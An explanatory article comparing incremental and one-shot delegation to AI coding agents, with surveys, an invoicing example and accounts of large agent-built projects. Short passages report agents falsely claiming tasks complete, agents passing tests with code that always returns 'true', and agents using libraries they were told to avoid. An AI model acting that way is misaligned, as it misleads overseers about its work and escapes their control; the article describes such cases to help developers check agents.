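# How much autonomy to give AI coding agents: bounded subproblems or whole tasks

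## Task size, design decisions and supervision: what autonomy consists of

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out software tasks. It reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task finished. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two of the best known. Agents followed code-completion tools, which only suggest the next few lines while a person types. Adoption has been quick. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

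Developers who use an AI coding agent have to decide how much work to hand over at a time. In incremental delegation, the developer splits the job into small pieces of a familiar kind, makes the design decisions, and checks each piece before handing over the next. In one-shot delegation, the developer states the whole goal in one request and leaves the design and method to the agent. People usually discuss this as a choice about autonomy, meaning how much an agent does and decides before a person checks its work. Autonomy in this sense includes the size of the task, who makes the design decisions, and how closely a person supervises the work, and these can vary separately.

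### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, often called a harness, gives it tools and runs them. The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. If the model answers with a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. That message ends the turn, whether it reports finished work or asks a question. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

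In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Nobody writes that sequence in advance, because each step depends on the output of the one before. *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example, a web service that returns the ten most visited addresses in a server log. The agent writes code to read the log, builds the service, and writes and runs tests. When a malformed log entry breaks a test, the agent adds a check on the input. It writes the documentation once all the tests pass.

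According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary turn ends when "Claude judges it has completed the task or needs additional context". This is a weak stopping rule because nothing outside the model has to confirm that judgement. Of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 41% reported that agents often claim completion while parts are missing or broken. Claude Code also offers a stricter loop, in which the developer states a condition, such as a page-speed score of 90 or more, and a separate evaluator model checks it each time the agent tries to stop. The evaluator sends the agent back to work until it meets the condition or runs out of permitted turns. This helps only when the goal can be stated as a checkable condition.

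Long sessions also fill the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once. The harness then replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. As a result, the model may continue without a constraint that the developer mentioned only at the start.

### Pull requests, acceptance tests and benchmarks

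Much of the evidence about agents comes from ordinary parts of software work, such as pull requests and acceptance tests. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that a project's maintainers may review, merge into the shared code or reject. An acceptance test automatically checks whether delivered software does what someone asked for. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents. One developer gave the agent acceptance conditions, counted how many of the matching tests passed, and then tried the feature by hand.

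A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare agents. TheAgentCompany, for example, contains 175 tasks meant to resemble those of an employee at a software company. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) points out that such scores measure what an agent can complete, but not how much help it would need from a person to reach a given level of performance.

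### One feature, delegated in two ways

A hypothetical British firm runs an invoicing service that has only billed in pounds. The service stores each amount as a decimal without a currency, calculates value added tax (VAT), produces a PDF for the customer and totals the amounts in a monthly revenue report. Some customers, including the UK branches of foreign companies, now want invoices in dollars, euros or yen.

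In the incremental version the developer settles the architecture before the agent writes anything. Architecture means the division of a program into parts, their interfaces and their data, which later work must build on. An interface is the agreed form in which one part calls another: what goes in, what comes out. The developer decides that an amount is a whole number of the currency's smallest unit plus a currency code, that the service fixes the exchange rate on the day it issues an invoice and saves it, and that old invoices stay in pounds. Six requests follow, each with its own check:

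1. Write a money type that holds the number and the code and refuses to add two different currencies. The check is a set of small tests, some of them in yen.
2. Write a function that takes two currencies and a date and returns the rate from a named provider, or an error if there is none. The check is a table of known rates.
3. Convert the stored invoices to pence and label them as pounds. Their sum must stay the same to the penny.
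4. Let the invoicing code accept a currency, save the day's rate and calculate the VAT in pounds as well. The check is ten worked invoices from the firm's accountant.
5. Show the currency and the VAT figure in pounds on the PDF. A person compares the output with an approved sample.
6. Make the revenue report add up in pounds at the saved rates. Last year's reports must come out unchanged.

The one-shot version reads: "Let us invoice customers in their own currency, and keep the existing tests passing." The finished code might be about as long, but the agent now has to make every decision that the developer made above, starting with how to store money. The payments company Stripe, in its documentation page *Supported currencies*, asks for whole numbers in the currency's smallest unit, so 1099 means 10.99 US dollars. With that format, code that always divides by 100 will print yen prices at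 a hundredth of their value, because the yen has no smaller unit in use. An agent could also store decimal amounts, or use floating-point numbers, which cannot represent 0.10 exactly.

Another design decision is when to convert currencies. The service could do it when it issues the invoice, when the customer pays or when the report runs, and the totals will differ as exchange rates move. Tax law narrows the choice. For a supply in the UK, an invoice may state its amounts in any currency but must give the total VAT payable in sterling, according to the *VAT Traders' Records Manual* from HMRC, the British tax authority. Article 230 of the EU's VAT directive similarly requires the VAT to appear in the member state's national currency, at a conversion rate that the directive prescribes. The code of a service that has only ever used pounds gives no indication of these rules. An agent may know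 them from its training data, or ask, but the existing tests would pass whether or not it followed them.

The decision about how to handle old invoices is the hardest to reverse. The agent could convert them, label them with their currency, or leave the currency blank and make all later code treat a blank as pounds. Choices like this last a long time. In Stripe's system, the Icelandic króna no longer has a subunit, but anyone charging 5 krónur must still send the number 500 for compatibility with older code.

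The agent also decides smaller questions, such as what to do when no exchange rate is available, whether to round each line or only the total, and which rate applies to a refund. Some of these questions concern requirements (what the software must do), some concern architecture, and some concern method, such as which library to use. Dividing the work is also part of method, since an agent with a large goal makes its own list of steps and may give some of them to sub-agents (separate agent sessions that it starts). The developer can also delegate only some of these decisions. If the developer adds the accountant's ten invoices to the one-line goal as acceptance tests, the firm keeps most of the requirements while the agent still decides the architecture.

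### Three components that vary independently

Autonomy has at least three components: the size of the task, the decisions left to the agent, and how often a person checks the work. The two versions of the invoicing job differ in the first two, but a person could check either version often or rarely.

A developer can hand over the entire currency feature and still approve every command. Claude Code's earlier default worked roughly this way, asking for approval of every file write and shell command. Anthropic concedes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users therefore could not start a large task and walk away. Someone working in that mode might approve a hundred actions without making one design decision. Conversely, a developer can hand over only the exchange-rate function, step 2 of the six, with its design already fixed, and let the agent write it unsupervised.

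Current tools also make it easy for a developer to control the design without closely supervising the work. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in which the agent reads the code and proposes a plan but edits nothing. The developer can rewrite the plan in a text editor, approve it, and then either confirm each edit or switch to auto mode, where a second model screens the agent's actions in place of a person. A developer who picks auto mode at that point keeps control of the design but gives up nearly all supervision of the execution. In recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode by default.

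Size is a poor guide to how much a decision matters. Changing the type of one database column takes a few lines, but every other part of the invoicing service depends on that column.

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) divides autonomy differently, separating the authority to execute a task from the authority to divide it, to start it and to change how people and agents work together. Treating division separately is useful because the two ways of delegating differ in who divides the task. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, observe that teams tend to bury such choices in prompts, tool definitions and runtime settings. This fits the invoicing case, where the wording of the request sets the task's size, the agent decides whatever the request omits, and a menu sets the supervision, so a team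 can easily end up with a combination that nobody chose.

### Five user roles, and what they leave out

Feng and colleagues, who created the best-known scale of supervision, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's makers design it to operate without user involvement. They name each level after the user's remaining role. The right-hand column shows these roles in the constructed example.

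| Role | What the user does | On the invoicing job |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request and acts only with approval | The developer writes the feature and the agent completes lines |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and execution, and can take over any part | The developer converts the old invoices while the agent writes the rate function |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks how refunds should work, then carries on |
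| 4. Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | The agent chooses a rate provider and asks for the access key |
| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and holds an off-switch | The developer finds the feature delivered |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision, while a far more capable one can stop for advice at every step. Their levels don't depend on task size either, so an approver may be overseeing a ten-minute fix or a month of work. Some other scales do include task size. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, lists one that runs from a system able to do a single automated task to one that does all tasks without oversight.

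The scale is less clear about the other two components. If the developer hands over the one-line currency goal and then confirms every command, the agent makes the plan and the developer only consents, which seems to make the developer an approver, level 4. But Feng and colleagues also write that an agent which must consult its user before each action has a low level of autonomy. The case fits both a high and a low level because the scale combines who decides with how often the agent stops. Wu and colleagues encountered a practical version of this problem when participants in their pilot found the five roles slow and hard to interpret. The team replaced the roles with a simple five-point rating from close supervision to independent work.

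Treating supervision as a single role also hides when the checking happens. Park and colleagues divide supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching (sending corrections), fixing by hand, and updating the standing instructions for next time. One participant described watching YouTube while the agent worked, but tested the result carefully afterwards. What gets checked also varies. Wu and colleagues stress that reviewing the finished code is separate from approving the agent's actions along the way, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

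A single level usually doesn't describe a whole product either. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the scale to 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025 and found that most span a range. ChatGPT Agent, for example, was placed at levels 2 to 4. The developers surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a coding agent with adjustable oversight, did not want a uniform level. The same programmer might want strict control over some files and looser control over others.

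The number of agents is another dimension. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that most debates about autonomy confuse how much a person lets one agent do on its own with how well that person coordinates many, and he puts the two on separate axes. A developer who gives the six invoicing subproblems to six agents at once keeps each task small and each interface fixed, but has six streams of work to check.

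## The case for splitting the work and keeping the design

Developers who would choose the six-request version of the invoicing job are often heavy users of agents themselves. They object to one-shot delegation because it hands over the design along with the coding. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, is the strictest. He wants developers to write by hand whatever gives a system its overall shape, such as the architecture and the interfaces, and to generate no more code in a day than they can review. He would give agents jobs they can finish without understanding the whole system, jobs where they can test their own results, and internal tools that nobody's revenue depends on. *AI Code Agents*, a short note from September 2025, contrasts a request for a function that uploads an image to a storage service with a request for a copy of Instagram, which leaves dozens of design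 decisions open.

### Why keep the design

The argument for splitting the work is that mistakes do more damage when they are found late. A duplicated function or a needless layer of code does little harm on its own, and a human programmer can add only a few a day, but agents can add thousands of lines in an afternoon. Zechner argues that each agent sees only part of the code and that its searches miss more of what already exists as the codebase grows, so it writes things again and the codebase grows further. By the time the developer finds that a new feature won't fit, they can't trust the tests either, because agents wrote those too. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal. Checking each piece limits how much later work is built on unnoticed mistakes.

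*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* points out another drawback of large changes. Code already in use has been through review, testing and use by real customers, some of whom depend on behaviour that nobody documented, such as the order of items in a data file. An agent that rewrites large parts of that code discards the evidence that it works.

The developer also knows things about the project that the agent doesn't. *Patterns for Reducing Friction in AI-Assisted Development* (Garg, 2026) describes an assistant that builds a service on Express.js, a popular web framework, when the project uses another, Fastify. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls such output "the average of the internet". In an article excerpted in Conffab's *Design-First Collaboration*, he writes that the assistant makes these choices without announcing them, so the developer finds them only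 by reading the code.

This premise is weaker than it looks, because anything a developer can write into six requests could also go into one. A stronger premise is that people often don't know what they want until they see something wrong. Zechner makes roughly this point when he says that developers learn what a system should be by writing it or watching it grow step by step.

Familiar subproblems are also easier to specify and check. In *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*, Lalit Maganti describes using an agent to build a set of tools for SQLite's database language. The language's grammar has more than 400 rules. He knew what the code for each should produce, so he could review the agent's version in a minute or two. Tests can't measure whether an interface is pleasant to use, and the agent did badly on the one that other programmers would use. He spent several days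 repairing it by hand.

Finally, a person who keeps the design can still repair the system. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* notes that a person can often fix broken code in seconds when an agent keeps trying and failing to fix it. Maganti found that this ability fades quickly. When he lost track of his code, he could no longer name the part he wanted changed, so the agent had to guess from his description and sometimes guessed wrong.

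### The method, applied to one step of the invoicing job

In Garg's version, the developer and agent agree on a design before the agent writes any code. They settle what the feature must do, then which components it needs, how those interact, and what goes in and out of each one. The developer then writes the tests, or reads and approves tests that the agent has drafted. For code that calculates something, *Design is Code* suggests that the developer fill in a table of inputs and correct outputs, with each row becoming a test.

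The developer then hands over one piece. Addy Osmani's rule in *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026* is one function, one bug or one feature at a time. Flavio Copes is more exact in *Work in small steps*, where a step is small enough if the developer can state one expected result, choose a check that proves it, review the whole change without skimming, and undo it without losing other work. Copes splits by behaviour instead of by technical layer, so each step produces something a person can try.

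In the invoicing job, the fourth request brings currencies and VAT in pounds into the invoicing code. Earlier steps have already produced the money type and the rate function. Three of the accountant's ten test invoices might look like this, with VAT at 20% and invented exchange rates:

| Invoice before VAT | VAT in the invoice's currency | Saved rate | VAT in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line of $1,000.00 | $200.00 | $1 = £0.80 | £160.00 |
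| One line of ¥150,000 | ¥30,000 | ¥200 = £1 | £150.00 |
| Three lines of €10.03 | €6.02 | €1 = £0.85 | £5.12 |

The yen row catches code that always divides by 100, which would give £1.50. The euro row shows that VAT should be rounded only on the total, as the accountant does it, which the written request leaves open. Rounding the VAT on each line would give €6.03 and £5.13.

In the request, the developer names the two existing components, includes the ten tests and tells the agent to leave the PDF and the revenue report alone. Suppose all ten tests pass, but the developer reads the change and sees that the agent has written its own rounding function, although the money type already contains one. No test would catch this. But the PDF and the report come next and might each use a different function, and anyone who later changes the rounding rule would have to find both. The developer tells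 the agent to use the existing function, runs the tests again and commits the change, saving a version the project can return to, before moving on to the PDF.

Over several sessions, someone also has to keep track of what the developer has decided. A Thoughtworks engineer who built a small library this way with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 kept a running context file so that a new session could start without repeating earlier explanations.

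### What experienced developers did in 2025

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, studied how common this way of working was. The title refers to "vibe coding", or trusting an agent's code without carefully reviewing it. Between August and October 2025, the team watched 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of professional experience work with agents for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers had chosen, then interviewed them. Most of the developers used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The team also emailed 4,141 people who had been active around AI-related projects on GitHub and analysed 99 replies, all from people with at least three years' professional experience.

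Eleven of the 13 observed developers worked on more than debugging, and all eleven kept control of the plan. Eight wrote it themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a plan the developer had written. Two of the plans had 70 steps or more, but the developers using them never gave the agent more than six steps at once. The median developer asked for 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer wanted to let users score annotations from 1 to 4 by pressing a key. In the prompt, the developer described the feature, listed three steps (the data type, the key bindings, the display), named the functions to change, and told the agent to do only the first step.

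How developers supervised the agent depended on how familiar they were with the work. Nine developers, all working within their own expertise, read every change. Three who were working on something unfamiliar didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions, tried out the program and in two cases refused to let it install packages. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing system. In the survey, half the respondents mentioned setting the requirements and design themselves, and on average they changed the agent's code about half the time.

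Huang and colleagues also counted how many respondents described each kind of work as suitable or unsuitable for agents:

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 18 | 3 |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
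| High-level plans, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Finished code in one go, with no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human decisions | 0 | 12 |
| Vague or open-ended tasks | 0 | 7 |

The figures come from free-text answers, so the last row means that seven people raised the subject and 92 didn't. Respondents disagreed about using agents for high-level planning, and many of those who liked it seem to have wanted a partner to argue with. Huang and colleagues recount a randomised trial from early 2025 in which sixteen experienced open-source maintainers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI. One possible explanation, which fits the row on specialist knowledge, is that the maintainers may have known things about their projects that the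 tools had no access to.

The study shows that in late 2025, experienced people who were keen on AI mostly kept design decisions for themselves. It doesn't show that they were right to, since nobody measured whether tighter control produced better software. In at least one exception, a developer observed in the study had used agents to move a project to React, a common library for user interfaces. The move took three days instead of an estimated two weeks, and the developer didn't think anyone had found a bug since.

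### From reading every line to guarding the structure

Agents have improved a good deal since then. One respondent had already noticed that some tasks no longer needed breaking up, as they had a few months earlier. Huang and colleagues accept that newer tools may change the suitability counts and reduce the need to read every line, but they expect supervision and clear instructions to remain necessary. First-hand accounts from before and after the study suggest that developers now insist on keeping less of the work for themselves.

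Birgitta Böckeler, who leads work on AI-assisted software delivery at Thoughtworks, spent several months using agents on existing codebases. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), she catalogued her interventions and sorted the agents' mistakes by how far the damage would have spread.

Some mistakes only delayed her own work, as when the agent blamed the wrong setting for a failed build. Others would have slowed her team down within a few weeks. During a migration, the agent tried to convert every component of a user interface at once, when converting one and connecting it to the server would have shown whether the approach worked. When a build ran out of memory, the agent raised the limit without checking why the build needed so much. The worst mistakes produced code that worked but would be harder to change months later, such as duplicate components, redundant tests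 and a parameter that the design didn't need. Her 20-odd years of experience mattered most for these. Custom instructions reduced the problems but didn't eliminate them.

That was in March 2025. At a conference a year later, Böckeler described agents running unsupervised for up to 20 minutes, according to InfoQ's *QCon London AI Coding State of the Game* (2026). She advised developers to base the level of supervision on how likely a mistake is, how serious it would be and how easily someone would detect it.

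Maganti tried both approaches on the same project. In January 2026 he left almost all the design and all the code to Claude Code. The result worked and came with more than 500 tests, but when he read it closely at the end of the month, he found functions scattered through random files and large parts he didn't understand. He threw it away and started again, this time making every decision and reviewing every change, and released the tools in mid-March. The comparison isn't clean, because the first attempt had shown the idea was feasible and left him tests to reuse, and he also changed programming language. Still, the first version failed because of its structure, which its tests didn't measure.

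Some developers now read much less code than Böckeler did in 2025. One developer, writing on threedots.tech in 2026, often skips reading user-interface code and relies on a layered architecture to keep it separate from the critical parts. In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Matt Webb as saying that he now looks at fewer lines of code and thinks more about architecture than ever before.

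By November, as Deschryver (2026) describes in *How I stay in control while building and delivering software with AI*, he left the implementation details to the agent and reviewed the reasoning behind a change, its match with the requirements and its fit with the overall design. But he designed and implemented the core of the data model himself, and the agent could change the rest of it only with his explicit approval. His reason was that better code can't recover information the application never stored. Likewise, later code in the invoicing service can't read the exchange rate from an invoice if nobody saved it on the day of issue. Deschryver also kept short records of each architectural choice, including rejected options, where people and agents could read them before planning a change. He still had the agent work in steps so that he could correct its direction.

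### Time, skill and bad structure

People who recommend this method admit that it takes time. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) describes learning it by doing his work twice, first by hand and then with an agent that couldn't see his solution. His rules were much like those above: split the work into separate, clear tasks, plan separately from execution, and give the agent a way to check its work. At that stage he felt no slower than before, but no faster either, because he was mostly babysitting the agent. The gains came later, when he left agents alone with tasks he was almost sure they would solve and did something else. Splitting the work didn't save him time by itself, though he may have learned from it which tasks he could stop watching. Garg concedes that a design discussion isn't worth the trouble for a quick utility function, and that the benefits he expects on larger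 work are still a hypothesis.

Böckeler answers that long runs postpone the effort. "The longer it goes without supervision, the more I have to review afterwards," she said in a talk covered by DevClass' *AI for software developers is in a 'dangerous state'* (2026). Her argument is persuasive only if the developer would review the result. None of these accounts measured developers' hours under both approaches, or whether agents succeed more often on divided work.

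The method also depends on skill. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 65 of the 99 respondents called their own expertise critical to using agents well, and a beginner may not recognise a bad interface or a missing test. Delegation may also erode that skill. Böckeler told DevClass that developers must always understand what is going on, but get less of the practice that teaches them how. Hashimoto partly addresses this by doing some work by hand while an agent handles the rest, though he worries about juniors who haven't yet learned the fundamentals. One-shot delegation gives a developer even less practice, but if it works, it also requires less skill, so this objection weakens the case for splitting more than the case for one-shot delegation.

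The hardest objection is that a developer can divide the job badly and get six pieces that each work correctly but together make the wrong system. Suppose the firm's finance team needed revenue at the exchange rate on the day of payment. All six checks would still pass, because they came from the same mistaken decision as the code. *Design docs considered harmful* argues that the most critical bugs come from misunderstanding the problem, and so advises against settling too much in advance. It recommends a one-paragraph statement of the problem and a list of the decisions that would be hard to reverse. Maganti made the opposite mistake and kept putting off key design decisions because agents made restructuring easy, and the code stayed confusing in the meantime.

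To avoid a bad structure, Deschryver asks the agent for several approaches, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, before choosing one, and shows quick prototypes to the people who will use the software. In the invoicing case, a sample revenue report might have exposed the mistake about dates. Zechner replies that developers who understand a poor design can see why it is poor and fix it. But they have to notice the problem first, and Zechner also assumes that an agent wouldn't have chosen a better structure. That assumption was weaker by July 2026, when *Software Design in the Agentic Age* (2026) observed that newer models seemed better at code quality and asked whether high-level design might be automated too.

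## The case for giving the agent the whole goal

Other developers would send the one-line invoicing request because they think the six-step version keeps the person, who is the slowest participant, in the middle of the job. Steve Yegge, a former Amazon and Google programmer, is blunt about this. According to O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, he compares a developer who reads code to a Formula One driver who parks mid-race to look at the engine.

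### Why let go of the design

The first reason is the volume of code changes. Anthropic merged about 2,500 a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, according to company figures that Willison quotes. If the changes stayed the same size, requiring a person to read every line would have meant twelve times as much reading in September as in May.

In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) discusses a proposal by Ankit Jain, who argues that code review worked badly even when people wrote all the code. Changes waited for days, and busy colleagues skimmed 500-line changes before approving them. Jain would have people write the acceptance criteria and leave the rest to automatic checks, restricted permissions, comparisons between rival attempts, and agents that try to break each other's work. Fowler is uneasy about this. When he is working at his best, he can express his intent precisely in code,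 and he finds it easier to change the code than to explain the change to a chatbot. He also finds specifications in ordinary language wordy and ambiguous.

Advocates also think that attempts now take so little work that developers can afford to discard them. The strongest argument for settling the architecture early was that a bad one is hard to replace, and programmers have long considered rewriting from scratch a mistake. If an agent can produce a second version in days, the developer can let it choose a structure, see how the program turns out, and start again if necessary. Chad Fowler, whom Fowler also quotes, accepts that code now takes little effort to produce, but thinks that discarding and rewriting it works only for components that fit into a larger architecture, not for a whole application. A second attempt also can't recover data that the first one never stored, as Deschryver warned.

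A structure fixed in advance may also be worse than one the agent finds along the way. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes starting from the view that it isn't obvious at the start how best to divide a large project. Yegge appeals to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods relying on raw computation keep beating methods built on human-designed structure. On this view, a stronger model will do better without a developer's six-step plan. This is an argument by analogy, since Sutton was writing about programs trained to play games such as chess and Go, where the rules determine who has won. No such rules determine whether one software architecture is better than another.

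This is why advocates put so much work into tests. An instruction specifies how to proceed, and the agent will follow it even if it is a bad idea. An acceptance test constrains only the result, and the developer can reuse it on every later attempt. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

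### How a developer hands over a whole goal

In the invoicing job, the developer would write a page about what the firm wants and then collect checks that don't depend on the design. The accountant's ten invoices, last year's revenue reports and the total of all old invoices would work, because none of them depends on how the service stores money. This method doesn't suit vague goals, such as Osmani's example of "improving user experience in general."

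Next comes an isolated environment, such as a container (a sealed-off workspace on a computer) with a copy of the code and some sample data, but no access to live customers. Isolation matters because the developer turns off the permission prompts. Carlini gave each agent its own container and ran it in a loop. A short script started a session with a standing prompt, waited for it to end and started another. Without the loop, the model would sooner or later stop to report or ask a question. OpenAI built a similar loop into Codex in April 2026 as the command /goal, Willison notes, and it runs until the model judges the goal complete or has used up its token budget. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies charge for model use.)

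Several agents can share the work. Carlini used sixteen, with no agent in charge. Each one claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' and deleted the file. Every new session started with no memory of the last, so he instructed the agents in the prompt to keep progress notes. He also had to redesign the tests for agents instead of people. The tests printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window. Because a model can't track time and may spend hours running tests, he included a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the cases.

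An agent that can see the tests can cheat on them. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) recalls agents at the security company StrongDM that passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". His team began describing how a user would work with the product and keeping those descriptions outside the codebase, where the agents couldn't adapt their code to them. In the invoicing job, the developer might give the agent seven of the accountant's invoices and hold back three to test its code.

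The person then judges the running program. If it is wrong, they change the goal, the tests or the environment and let the agent try again. They don't fix the code by hand, because that wouldn't prevent the same mistake in the next session.

### Four large projects, as their builders describe them

The fullest accounts of this method come from four people: Carlini at Anthropic; Lin at Cursor, which makes a code editor; Lopopolo (2026), whose *Harness engineering* describes a product at OpenAI; and Sumner (2026), whose *Rewriting Bun in Rust* covers a toolkit for running JavaScript programs that Anthropic bought in December 2025. All four work for companies that sell models or coding agents, and they were reporting on projects they found worth writing about. Their accounts show what agents have managed at least once, but don't give a success rate. Carlini comes closest, because he gave successive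 Claude models the same task. The first Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

| Project | Builder | Date and model | Time | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Carlini | February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Two weeks | 100,000 lines | Just under $20,000 |
| Web browser | Lin | January 2026, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | About a week | Over 1 million lines | Not given |
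| Internal product at OpenAI | Lopopolo | August 2025 to February 2026, Codex, at first with GPT-5 | Five months | About 1 million lines | Not given |
| Port of Bun from Zig to Rust | Sumner, quoted by Willison | May 2026, mostly a pre-release Claude Fable 5 | 11 days | 535,496 lines translated | About $165,000 |

A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini wanted a C compiler that used only the Rust programming language's standard library, was compatible with the established compiler GCC, and could compile Linux. He specified a few parts of the design, such as an internal format that would allow several rounds of optimisation, and left the details to the agents. Their compiler can build a working Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

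GCC also served as a reference program. At first each agent took a different failing test, which worked well until they tried to compile Linux. Then all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling a random majority of the Linux files with GCC and the remainder with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the bug had to involve the remainder, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC too. This let each agent look for a different bug.

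Carlini acknowledges the compiler's faults. It still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on PC processors. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. By the end, new features and fixes often broke old ones, and he tried hard to remove several limitations but did not fully succeed. According to Willison, Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the code and compared it to a competent textbook implementation. That is a respectable result, but few business applications have a textbook that explains how to build them.

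Sumner had an even better check for Bun, which he wanted to move to Rust because the Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a different language from Bun's own code, so the same million or so assertions could test both the old version and the new one. Sixty-four Claude sessions translated the code in about two days while other agents looked for faults in every commit, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. None of the new code compiled at first, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 more hours.

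Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output, and when something went wrong he changed the loop that produced the code. According to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, he wrote on 5 May that there was a "very high chance" of all the code being thrown out. He merged it nine days later. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. It starts 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner says that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code.

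However, the port is weak evidence that agents choose good architectures. The new code closely matched the old, whose design people had been working out since 2021, so the agents had few design decisions to make even though the task was enormous.

Newer projects also tend to imitate something that already works. In November 2026 Amazon released an emulator of its cloud services so that developers can test programs without paying for the real ones. Willison reports that a large group of agents made 29,684 commits to it in three weeks. In *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, Suiche describes a Windows-like operating-system core that Fable 5 started from an empty folder and got to boot in 38 minutes of active work. Over the next eight days, mostly with Opus 4.8, it grew until it could run real Windows programs, which are a demanding test.

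### A browser and a product with looser goals

Conformance suites, the collections of tests that come with web standards and that any browser should pass, provided a partial check on Lin's browser. Willison called these suites "the cheat code" in a note that appears in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). He also noticed faults that anyone could see, such as a garbled tab name and a Google homepage with unstyled buttons.

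Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a single agent quickly failed at the browser. It lost track of what it was doing and kept announcing success when it was far from finished. A group of equal agents did little better. Twenty of them slowed to the pace of one to three because they kept waiting for access to a shared file, and they avoided the hard tasks. Lin succeeded with a hierarchy in which planning agents divided the job and worker agents each completed one piece. This final system ran for a week without intervention and reached about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin had to tolerate some broken code, because when he required every commit to be perfect, a single typo could stall the whole system while many agents tried to fix it.

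The first version of the browser, which didn't run JavaScript, settled on an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser. Lin blames the specification. Agents told to implement web standards also spent time on obscure features, and they used outside libraries although he had asked for a browser built from scratch. For a later run, he listed the forbidden libraries. In that run, the agents also split the program into many self-contained parts. The code was badly broken for a while, but they had it working again within days. The project supports the claim that agents can repair a poor structure at a scale few human teams would attempt, but the agents had also built that structure, after a person left something out of the instructions.

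Cursor tried the same approach to move its own editor's interface from one library to another. The agents took more than three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed the automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review, so the code had to be read after the agents had finished.

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI had no reference program. They were building a new product, with hundreds of internal users, and had a rule against writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo estimates the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. People could review the changes but didn't have to. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, many of them overnight.

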